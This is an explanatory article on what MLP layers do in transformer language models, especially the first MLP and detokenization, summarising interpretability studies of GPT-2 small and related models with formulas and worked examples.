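# What MLP layers do in language models, and whether the early ones turn tokens into words

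## How a transformer layer works: attention, the MLP and tokens

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each layer has two parts: an attention block, which brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward block or MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a trained model computes its outputs, began mostly with attention. Researchers later asked whether the first MLPs have a distinct function, and whether it includes joining fragments of words into words.

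### From text to vectors

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It cuts by statistical criteria, so frequent strings have their own token and rarer ones are split into pieces. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, far fewer than the words and names in ordinary text. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Libertarian", which the tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often study, splits into "Liber" and "tarian". A different tokenizer split the same word into "Libert" and "arian". A space before a word can also change how it is split. " Ralph" is often a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph".

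The model then looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry. In the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers, these vectors have 768 numbers each. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position, so the starting point for token $t_i$ at position $i$ is

$$x_i^0 = W_E[t_i] + p_i .$$

Most newer models drop $p_i$ and instead encode position inside the attention block, by rotating the vectors that attention compares (rotary position embedding, or RoPE). Either way, the vector for "tarian" contains no information about "Liber" yet. Apart from position, it would be the same if the word were "vegetarian" or "authoritarian" and the tokenizer had split off the same ending.

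### The residual stream

From here on the model keeps one running vector per position, the residual stream, and every block adds its output to it. With $x^l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write a layer as two additions:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

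The formula omits layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each block. Because each block only adds to the vector, the final vector is the original embedding plus everything the blocks added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one block adds stays there for all later blocks unless one of them adds its negative.

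After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If the text so far is "the Libertarian", a good model should give " Party" a high score. It computes that score only from the vector at "tarian", so information about "Liber" can affect the prediction only if it has reached that vector by the last layer.

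### Attention

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs simply add up. GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, each working in 64 dimensions. For position $i$, a head computes

$$A_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

The left-hand formula compares a "query" made from the current vector with a "key" made from each vector up to and including the current one, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. The restriction $j \le i$ excludes later tokens because the model has to predict them. The right-hand formula makes a "value" from each of those vectors, averages the values using these weights, and maps the result back to the full width of the stream. A head at "tarian" that gives most of its weight to "Liber" therefore adds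 a transformed copy of part of the "Liber" vector to the stream at "tarian".

The sum over $j$ is the only place in the model where the computation at one position uses information from another. The embedding lookup, the normalization, the MLP and the unembedding each involve a single index $i$. Without its attention blocks, the model could at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", however many MLPs it had.

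Attention is also more limited than its formula suggests. The weights $A_{ij}$ depend on the input in a complicated, nonlinear way, but once they are computed, the head only applies fixed matrices and takes a weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues use this to analyze models that have only attention blocks. They record the weights and freeze them, which makes the output scores a linear function of the tokens.

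### The MLP

The older, plain form of the MLP has two matrices with a nonlinear function $f$ between them:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x).$$

In GPT-2 small, $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, $f$ acts on each one separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ brings them back down to 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate values is a neuron. This computation is equivalent to a sum over neurons, $\sum_k f(w^{\text{in}}_k \cdot x)\, w^{\text{out}}_k$. Neuron $k$ computes how far the input $x$ points along its direction $w^{\text{in}}_k$, applies $f$, and adds its output vector $w^{\text{out}}_k$ in proportion to the result. The simplest choice of $f$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. GPT-2 uses a similar but smooth function, the GELU.

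Without $f$, the two matrices would collapse into one linear map, whose response to two things together is always the sum of its responses to each. Such a map cannot recognise a word by responding to two tokens together but to neither alone. A neuron with a ReLU can do this. Suppose the stream at "tarian" contains a component of size 1 that marks the current token as "tarian", and a second component of size 1, put there by attention, that marks the previous token as "Liber". A neuron with weight 1 on both and a constant offset of −1.5 gets 0.5 when both are present and −0.5 when only one is, so after the ReLU it outputs 0.5 for the pair and 0 for either half alone. Real neurons are seldom this tidy.

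The MLP is the main nonlinear step at a single position, though not the only one. Layer normalization is also nonlinear, because it divides the vector by a measure of the vector's own spread, but it scales all directions by the same factor. The softmax in attention is nonlinear as well, but it acts on the weights between positions.

Many recent models have a gated MLP instead, usually the variant with the name SwiGLU:

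$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{in}}\,x\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron now multiplies two measurements of the input, so it can respond to a conjunction even more directly than the neuron in the example. Shazeer (2020) proposed this form in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* and compared it with the plain one on a model of width 768. The third matrix adds parameters, so he cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the two versions exactly equal in size. The gated versions predicted missing text better. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood, and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2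 among the models that use SwiGLU.

### Counting parameters

In a model of width $d$, the query, key, value and output matrices are each $d \times d$ when combined across heads. An attention block therefore has $4d^2$ parameters, or 2.36 million at GPT-2 small's width of 768. The MLP has two matrices of size $d \times 4d$, for a total of $8d^2$ parameters, or 4.72 million. This is why MLPs are usually said to hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters (Elhage and colleagues; Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026).

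That fraction counts only the parameters in the layers. GPT-2 small has 84.9 million parameters in its twelve layers and another 38.6 million in its embedding table, which has 50,257 × 768 entries. Including the table and the position vectors lowers the MLPs' share to about 46 percent. The table makes up a much smaller share of large models, because the number of parameters in each layer grows with the square of the width, while the table grows only in proportion to it.

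A block's parameter count measures its capacity, but doesn't by itself show how much work the block does. A block with many weights may write little that later layers use, while a small one may write something that all of them depend on. Attention also compares every position with every earlier one, which takes more computation as the text gets longer but no extra weights.

### Sequential and parallel blocks

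The two additions given above describe a sequential block: attention writes first, and the MLP of the same layer takes the updated stream as its input. Some models have parallel blocks, in which both parts take the same input:

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l) + \text{MLP}(x^l).$$

GPT-2 and the Llama models are sequential. GPT-J and the Pythia models, both from the open research group EleutherAI, are parallel.

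The choice between a sequential and a parallel design matters most in the first layer, where it determines what information the MLP can use. Researchers usually number layers from zero, so this MLP is called MLP0. In a sequential model, MLP0 at "tarian" receives the embedding of "tarian" plus any information the first attention block has moved there from "Liber", so it can in principle respond to the pair. This requires at least one head in that block to give weight to the previous fragment. In a parallel model, MLP0 receives only the embedding of "tarian", so its output depends only on the current token (and its position, if the model adds position vectors at the start). One could compute that output once for every vocabulary entry and store the results in a table. The first MLP that could join two fragments in such a model is MLP1.

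### Detokenization, and how to test for it

Detokenization is the process by which a model combines the several tokens of a word or name into a single representation. The term goes back to 2022 work by Elhage and other Anthropic researchers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) studied it in words missing from the vocabulary and in words that have their own token but that the experimenters deliberately split. The artificial splits are useful because researchers can compare the model's representation of the split word with that of the intact word.

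*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) turns that comparison into a score called canonicity. The score is the cosine similarity between the vector at the last fragment of the split word and the vector of the same word as one token, both taken from the second-to-last layer. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. In Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, the split "ad" + "vanced" leads to nearly the same predictions as the intact word, with "technology" among the likely continuations. After "advance" + "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". Canonicity tracks the model's behaviour across the paper's whole pool of words. Splits in the top fifth for canonicity gave the same most likely next token as the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those in the bottom fifth.

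To find out which block is responsible, researchers use ablation, which removes a component's output while the model runs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. When Busigin and Pinter did this to MLP1 at the last fragment, average canonicity in Llama2-7B fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs. If this is done to MLP0 at "tarian", later layers still receive MLP0's average output, but nothing from MLP0 that is specific to "tarian". The choice of method matters when a large part of a block's output is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes that constant part too, so some of the damage may come from later layers receiving inputs unlike any in training.

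Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the model into another to see what information it carries. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on "po" + "or" and on "err" + "or". When they copied the layer 1 attention block's output at "or" from the first run into the second, the late-layer vector matched "poor" instead of "error". Zhang and colleagues describe a variant that adds noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" until the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restores single activations from a clean run to see which ones bring the answer back.

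### What a difference in loss means

Many experiments report a change in loss. The loss on one token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and papers report the average over many tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and lower is better. A rise of 0.1 nats divides the probability of the right token by $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$, so a probability of 20 percent would drop to about 18 percent. Shazeer's change from ReLU to SwiGLU lowered the loss at the end of training from 1.677 to 1.636. If his logarithms are natural, as is usual, that raised the probability of the right token by about 4 percent on average.

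A rise of 0.1 nats in average loss may mean that every token became slightly less likely, or that the loss on one token in twenty rose by 2 nats, making that token more than seven times less likely, while the other nineteen stayed the same. Damage confined to split words could look like the second case.

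## What attention-only accounts explain and what they omit

Much of researchers' first detailed understanding of transformers came from models with no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues trained models with at most two layers of attention and worked out from the weights how they turned input into predictions. Researchers later used this approach to explain in detail one behaviour of GPT-2 small, which does have MLPs.

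### Reading a model from its weights

An attention head's computation splits into two parts. The first determines which positions the head attends to. Position $i$ gives position $j$ the score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, so the query and key matrices affect the score only through their product. The second part determines what the head copies from those positions, and it depends only on $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. For example, a head at "tarian" gives weight to "Liber" because of its QK matrix, but once that weight is set, only the OV matrix affects what the head copies from "Liber".

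Now take a model with no layers at all, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. If $t_i$ is a vector with a 1 at the entry for the current token and 0 elsewhere, the model's scores are $W_U W_E\, t_i$. Such a model can learn only bigrams, pairs of adjacent tokens such as "Barack" and "Obama". Adding one layer of attention gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j .$$

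Multiplying out the layers turns the model into a sum, with one term for each route from an input token to the output. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. The first term is the direct route, which can only affect bigrams. Every other term goes through one head, and its matrix $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ is a table of how much each possible source token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. A second table of the same size, $W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E$, gives the attention score for every pair of tokens.

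The two tables together describe skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together affect the probability of the next token. For example, if "Israel" came earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". Most heads in the one-layer model mainly copy, meaning they raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. By a test based on the eigenvalues of the OV table, 10 of the 12 heads do this.

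Some of these heads partly specialize in split words. When the current token is the fragment "R", they attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". So attention alone can help a model finish a split name that has already appeared in the text. It does this without building a representation of the whole name at the last fragment, which detokenization requires.

With two layers, one head can use what another has written. The main result is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again. In the first layer, a previous-token head has already copied information about A into the stream at B. In the second layer, the induction head at the new A attends to B, because the token before it was A, and raises B's score. If there is no match, it attends to the first token of the text and adds little.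 Induction heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English can't help. A later correction fixed an error in the measure of how heads combine. Two of the induction heads also depended on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit was less simple than it first appeared.

Elhage and colleagues also report that large transformers with MLPs form many induction heads, built from the same basic parts as those in attention-only models.

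### Why the framework left out MLPs

The path expansion works because each attention layer is linear once its attention pattern is fixed. The GELU inside an MLP prevents the same treatment, so understanding an MLP requires finding out what its individual neurons respond to. Elhage and colleagues had little success with this and called the omission of MLPs "a major weakness of our work". MLPs hold two-thirds of a normal model's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues expected that even less than the remaining third could be understood without them, because many attention heads use MLP outputs or produce inputs for MLPs.

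They did derive how a neuron in the first MLP gets its input. Leaving out normalization and offsets, the value that neuron $k$ receives at position $i$ is

$$a_{i,k} = w^{\text{in}}_k \cdot \Big( W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j \Big).$$

At "tarian", this is a contribution from "tarian" itself plus one from "Liber" scaled by how much attention "Liber" receives. The earlier example of a neuron that fires only for the pair used the same sum, but here one can read the contributions from the weights. Neurons about 5 percent of the way through a model (around layer 2 of 40) were one exception to the general difficulty, because they often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

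### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies a behaviour of GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The main measure was the logit difference, the right name's score minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of cases.

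Their explanation consists of 26 attention heads out of 144, in seven classes:

| Class of head | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | copies information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal by another route |
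| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | mostly "Mary" | copies the name it attends to into the output |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | mostly "Mary" | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | takes over if the name movers are gone |

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to a later component. The replacements came from sentences with three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped, that connection mattered. To test the whole circuit, they mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages from the same kind of sentence. The circuit's 26 heads kept 87 percent of the original logit difference.

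The account also predicts that if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. After the extra sentence "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Repeating "John" instead did not increase errors. This result is better evidence for the account than the 87 percent match, because a close match can come from an incomplete circuit. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads matched the full model even more closely, but it matched less well than the larger circuit when further heads were removed from both circuit and model.

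In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili repeated the analysis while training GPT-2 small further on the task. The logit difference rose to 26.83 after 100 passes through the data. They searched for the circuit again at each stage, and the heads they found accounted for at least 98.4 percent of the model's performance. The original heads had become stronger, and new heads performed the same functions. When they instead trained the model to answer with the subject, the logit difference fell to −11.06 after five passes. They traced this change mostly to heads already in the circuit. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

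### How the experiments kept MLPs out of the circuit

These results don't show that GPT-2 small can do the task with attention alone, because Wang and colleagues left all twelve MLPs running when they tested the circuit. The 87 percent is the performance of 26 heads plus every MLP in the model. Path patching also recomputes the MLPs between one head and the next. If a later head can use an early head's signal only after an MLP has transformed it, the circuit diagram still shows a direct arrow between the two heads.

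Even the evidence that name movers copy names depends on an MLP. "Interpretability in the Wild" multiplied a name's vector by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95 percent of cases, against less than 20 percent for an average head. But the vector came from the residual stream after the first MLP, so the result shows that these heads can copy names after MLP0 has processed them, not whether they could copy names from the raw embedding.

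In a side experiment, removing MLPs one at a time left performance good for every layer except the first. Without MLP0, the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one on average. The later MLPs also matter as a group, since removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, about as bad as removing MLP0 alone. A difference of −1.1 means the wrong name is about three times as likely as the right one.

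The later MLPs matter jointly, even though the model can do without any one of them. They may do overlapping work, as the name movers and their backups do. Removing all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent. Alternatively, each later MLP may make a small contribution that becomes important in total. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but it does show that only MLP0 was indispensable on its own.

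Comparing two prompts can also miss an MLP completely, even if researchers include MLPs in the search. Suppose MLP0 adds a component to every first name that marks it as a person's name, and the name movers need this component to find it. "Mary" and "Alice" both have it, so copying it from one sentence into the other changes nothing. Mean ablation has the same limitation because it keeps whatever is constant across the reference sentences, such as the fact that a head is writing some name. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept this shared information to isolate how the model selects between names, and the method serves that purpose well.

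The choice of words had a similar effect. Every name, place and object in the sentences was a single token, which kept positions aligned when the authors computed averages. The model therefore never had to join the fragments of a name, and the circuit doesn't show which component would have done it. Chhabra and colleagues' study has the same limits because it followed the original procedure. They studied only attention heads because, they said, the MLPs' mechanisms didn't change during training, but an MLP can be necessary for a task without changing as the model gets better at it.

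### What attention lacks

A more general argument about the missing MLPs comes from Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*. Each layer of their models has the form

$$x' = x + \sigma(g)\, W_O A W_V u ,$$

where $u$ is the normalized stream, $A$ is the attention pattern and $\sigma(g)$ is one learned number per layer. They prove three results about such layers.

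If $A$ is fixed, the update is a linear function of $u$, because $W_V$, $A$ and $W_O$ are all linear maps. The path expansion relies on this linearity.

Before $W_O$ is applied, each head's output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the value vectors $W_V u_j$ at positions up to $i$, because the softmax weights are never negative and sum to one. If a head at "tarian" divides its attention between the two fragments of "Libertarian", this average is $\alpha\, v_{\text{Liber}} + (1-\alpha)\, v_{\text{tarian}}$, a point on the line between two vectors that each depend on one fragment. The head can blend the fragments in any proportion, but it cannot add a new direction that represents the word. Ndubuaku and colleagues conclude that an attention layer selects and moves content already in the context.

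The last result concerns an input of a single token. The only possible attention weight is then 1, and a network of $L$ layers reduces to

$$x_L = \prod_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \left( I + \frac{B_\ell}{\rho_\ell} \right) x_0 ,$$

with the factors in layer order. The matrices $B_\ell$ are constant, and $\rho_\ell$ is the overall size of the vector as it enters layer $\ell$. The whole network is therefore a linear map apart from $L$ scalars, one per layer. A 20-layer model has 20 numbers with which to treat tokens nonlinearly, whereas MLP0 in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons that each respond nonlinearly to the same token. The same restriction applies to the first position of any longer text, because it can attend only to itself. If a model needs to rework each token's embedding in a complicated way before it looks at the context, attention is badly suited to the job.

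Attention as a whole is still nonlinear, because the pattern $A$ depends on the input. The score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ involves two tokens, and the softmax exponentiates it. Suppose a head at "tarian" can attend either to the previous token or to the first token of the text, which has a score of 2. If the previous token is "Liber" and scores 5, it gets $e^5/(e^5+e^2)$, or 95 percent of the weight. A different previous token that scores 0 gets only 12 percent. The head thus writes strongly when "Liber" comes right before "tarian" and weakly otherwise, which is a kind of pair detection without an MLP.

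For a given source token, the current token can change the strength of such a head's output but not its content. This limit explains errors that Elhage and colleagues found in their one-layer models. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". An MLP could avoid the problem by having one neuron for "keep" with "in" and another for "keep" with "at". An attention-only model needs extra heads or layers to separate the two cases. The three results therefore show what a layer loses without its MLP, but they do not prove that a deep stack of attention layers couldn't make up for it. Whether it does depends on training, and the models that Ndubuaku and colleagues trained recovered most of the loss when extra attention layers replaced the MLPs.

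### Freezing attention to study the MLPs

MLP layers also become linear once their gates are frozen. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* extended the method to current models by freezing these gates and the scale factors in the normalization as well. For a given input, the final vector is then exactly the sum of the input token vectors, each multiplied by its own matrix. In the open model Qwen 3 14B, the relative error was below $10^{-13}$. But the matrices are valid only for that one input. Freezing also doesn't explain why a gate took the value it did or why a head attended where it did.

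Unlike the early work on heads, circuit tracing, which Ameisen and other Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, focuses on the MLPs. It replaces them with a trained substitute made of features, units that are active on few inputs and that researchers can often label by the text that activates them. It holds the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. The result is a graph of how features affect one another on a particular prompt. For "Libertarian", such a graph could show a feature for the whole word at "tarian", with an arrow to it from "Liber". Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph would not explain why a head at "tarian" attended to "Liber".

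## The first MLP as an extension of the token embedding

In Wang and colleagues' experiments on indirect objects, MLP0 was the only MLP that GPT-2 small needed. One explanation is that the embedding table supplies only a first version of each token's vector, and MLP0 turns it into the version that later heads and MLPs use to identify the token. If so, without MLP0 the later layers would receive information about which token is where in a form they cannot use.

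### The effective embedding

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, call this second version the effective embedding. To compute it for a token $t$, they take the token's vector from the embedding table, leave out the first attention block, and pass the vector through MLP0:

$$e(t) = \text{MLP}_0(W_E[t]).$$

Each GPT-2 block runs attention before the MLP, so in a normal run MLP0 also receives information that attention has moved from earlier tokens. With attention ablated, $e(t)$ depends on $t$ alone. The formula also omits the position vector and the original embedding, which in a normal run stays in the residual stream along with MLP0's output. Computing $e(t)$ for all 50,257 vocabulary entries gives a second embedding table the same size as the first. Researchers can then use this table in place of $W_E$ in the path expansion, so that a head's effect on the output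 becomes $W_U W_{OV}\, e(t)$.

McDougall and colleagues needed this table to explain head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (heads and layers are numbered from zero), one of the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. On ordinary text, the head lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict and that has already occurred. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

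The head's weights show this behaviour when the effective embedding is the input. For 84.70 percent of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes its own score one of the ten that fall most. The attention weights also fit this behaviour. When the query is a predicted token's output vector, the best-matching key in the vocabulary is that token's own effective embedding in 95.72 percent of cases.

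GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, so the head might just be matching similar vectors. To check, McDougall and colleagues used effective embeddings for the queries as well as the keys, and tokens then matched themselves much less reliably. The head therefore connects two different representations of a word, one for a word the model is about to predict and one for a word already in the text.

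These percentages don't show that the raw embedding would work worse. For a more direct measurement, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on the indirect-object sentences and split the head's preference for one name over the other into contributions from all earlier components. MLP0 made the largest contribution on the key side, where the head reads the names, even though the same vector also contained the original embedding and the outputs of nine further layers.

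### Subtracting the original embedding

If later layers identify tokens from MLP0's output, they shouldn't need the original embedding. McDougall and colleagues tested this, crediting the result to Ryan Greenblatt. They ran the first layer of GPT-2 small normally, then subtracted the token's embedding from the stream just after MLP0 had added its output, so layers 1 to 11 ran without the embedding. They used 3,000 documents of at least 1,024 tokens from OpenWebText, an open copy of the kind of data OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and averaged the loss over the first 1,024 positions of each document.

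The loss was 3.047 for the normal model and 3.044 without the embedding. This 0.003-nat fall raises the probability of the right token by about 0.3 percent on average, too little to matter. But removing something a model relies on nearly always makes its predictions worse, so the lack of a rise suggests that the model wasn't relying on the embedding.

The result shows that layers 1 to 11 of GPT-2 small can do without a separate copy of the embedding. It doesn't show that the model can do without the embedding altogether, because the first attention block and MLP0 had both used it before the subtraction. It also doesn't show that the effective embedding is enough by itself, because MLP0 ran on its normal input, including the output of attention, so the remaining vector could contain information about earlier tokens. A stricter test would replace the whole stream after layer 0 with $e(t)$ and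 measure how much the loss rises.

If MLP0's output is much larger than the embedding, subtracting any vector of the embedding's size might barely affect the loss. Subtracting the embedding of a random other token would be a useful control. If that also left the loss unchanged, the original result would be weaker evidence about what later layers use.

### One table for input and output

McDougall and colleagues suggest that the shared table may explain why MLP0 matters so much in GPT-2. They cite Elhage and colleagues, who observed that a model with no layers cannot represent bigrams accurately if it uses the same table to embed and unembed tokens.

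A two-token example shows the difficulty. Let the table give "Barack" the vector $(2, 1)$ and "Obama" the vector $(1, 2)$. With a shared table, the score of one token after another is the dot product of their two vectors. With the current token in the rows and the next token in the columns, both in the order "Barack", "Obama", the scores are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

"Obama" after "Barack" and "Barack" after "Obama" both score 4, because the two scores are the same dot product. Training can't raise one without raising the other, even though "Barack Obama" is common in real text and "Obama Barack" is rare.

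Even with equal scores, the model could make "Barack" unlikely after "Obama" by giving many other words higher scores there, because softmax compares each score with those of all other tokens. But a shared table also tends to favour predicting the current token again, as McDougall and colleagues note. Suppose that after "Barack" the model scores "Obama" above "Barack". With $b$ and $o$ for the two vectors, this means $b \cdot o > b \cdot b$, which is possible only if $o$ is longer than $b$. Then $o \cdot o > b \cdot o$, so "Obama" scores even higher after "Obama" than after "Barack".

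MLP0 can remove the symmetry because it changes the vector of the current token and leaves the output table as it is. Suppose it adds $(-1, 3)$ at "Barack" and $(-2, -3)$ at "Obama". The stream then contains $(1, 4)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and the scores become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 9 \\ -3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now "Obama" is the better guess after "Barack", and neither name is favoured after "Obama".

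This explains why some computation has to come between the two uses of the table, but not why an MLP should do it. A linear map can break the symmetry too. A head in the first layer that attends to its own position adds a fixed matrix times the current embedding, and if that matrix isn't symmetric, the scores won't be either. The argument would also have to show, for example, that the corrections differ too much from token to token for one matrix to supply them all.

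The argument also implies that MLP0 should matter less in models with separate tables. A relevant experiment in *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) used a trained decoder, the tuned lens, to estimate the best next-token prediction from the stream of GPT-2 small after its first layer and from the output of MLP0 in Pythia-1.4B, which has separate tables. The predictions were mostly common bigrams, such as " time" after " first" and " morning" after " Sunday".

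For GPT-2 small, this fits the shared-table account, since " morning" is seldom followed by " Sunday". But Pythia's MLP0 also writes information about likely next words, even though Pythia could store bigrams in its two tables without MLP0, so the shared table can't be the only reason MLP0 does this. The comparison is incomplete, however, because a trained decoder might recover the same bigrams from Pythia's raw embeddings.

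### Tasks that depend on MLP0

Several studies of particular tasks also found that MLP0 was important, though most were looking for something else. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) tested GPT-2 small on continuing sequences spread over short sentences, such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." The measure was the score of the correct next item minus the score of the last item given. The researchers mean-ablated each MLP in turn, using averages from prompts that had the same kind of items in random order. The table shows the percentage of the original score difference that the model lost after each ablation.

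| MLP removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 62.58 | 95.98 | 84.80 |
| MLP9 | 71.33 | 84.10 | 83.97 |
| Largest loss among the other ten | 32.71 | 49.24 | 41.33 |

These averages suit the question well because, for months, they removed only what MLP0 writes about which month it is. That loss destroyed most of the model's performance.

MLP9 was about as important, apparently for a different reason. When Lan and colleagues decoded the stream after each layer, the right answer usually appeared only after MLP9. A large drop therefore doesn't show what a block does. They suggested that MLP0 acts as a "further embedding", which fits the numbers, but they didn't test this separately.

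Grammatical number gives more specific evidence. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a mask to select neurons within one block whose joint output separates singular from plural nouns. They trained it on the last noun of phrases such as "the farmer near the parents", where the subject is the first noun. Then they removed the selected neurons and checked whether the model still preferred "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones.

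In GPT-2 small, removing neurons from MLP0 caused the largest drop in accuracy, leaving the model close to chance at choosing the verb form. Removing equally many random neurons made little difference. A better embedding should contain the fact that "parents" is plural, since that depends on the word itself. Matching the verb to the subject depends on the rest of the sentence, and Lepori and colleagues traced that step to the attention block of layer 6.

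The evidence from dates is weaker. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model should continue with a number above 32, and on average it gave such numbers 81.7 percentage points more probability than the others. MLPs 8 to 11 do most of the comparing. They get the "32" from attention heads in layers 5 to 9, which depend mainly on MLPs 0 to 3 at the position of "32", together with three heads in the first layer. The experiment doesn't separate MLP0's contribution from that of the next three MLPs.

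Gould and colleagues studied what the effective embedding contains by searching for successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in an ordered series, for example "Tuesday" when the head attends to "Monday". They passed each token through only the embedding table, MLP0, a single head and the unembedding. The tokens included numbers, days, months and letters, and a head counted as a successor head if the correct next item scored highest in its series for more than half of them. For heads that pass this test, MLP0's output contains enough information about the token to identify the next item.

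Gould and colleagues trained two linear maps to split MLP0's output in Pythia-1.4B into a part for the kind of series a token belongs to and a part for its place in that series. Combining the series part of "Monday" with the place part of the Roman numeral "VI" gave "Saturday", the sixth day, though the maps had not seen Roman numerals in training. Some individual neurons in MLP0 respond to every tenth number, and removing them lowers the probability of the correct next item. MLP0 therefore adds some of this structure to what the embedding table provides.

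The same experiment shows a limit of any representation without context. When combined with the series part of "1", the numeral "VII" gave 7 but "V" gave 22, because V is also the twenty-second letter of the alphabet. The effective embedding has only one vector for "V", whether it occurs in a king's name or in a list of letters, so later layers have to distinguish the two meanings.

### Models other than GPT-2 small

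The subtraction test results come only from GPT-2 small, as do most of the ablation results. There is less evidence from other models, and it is less consistent.

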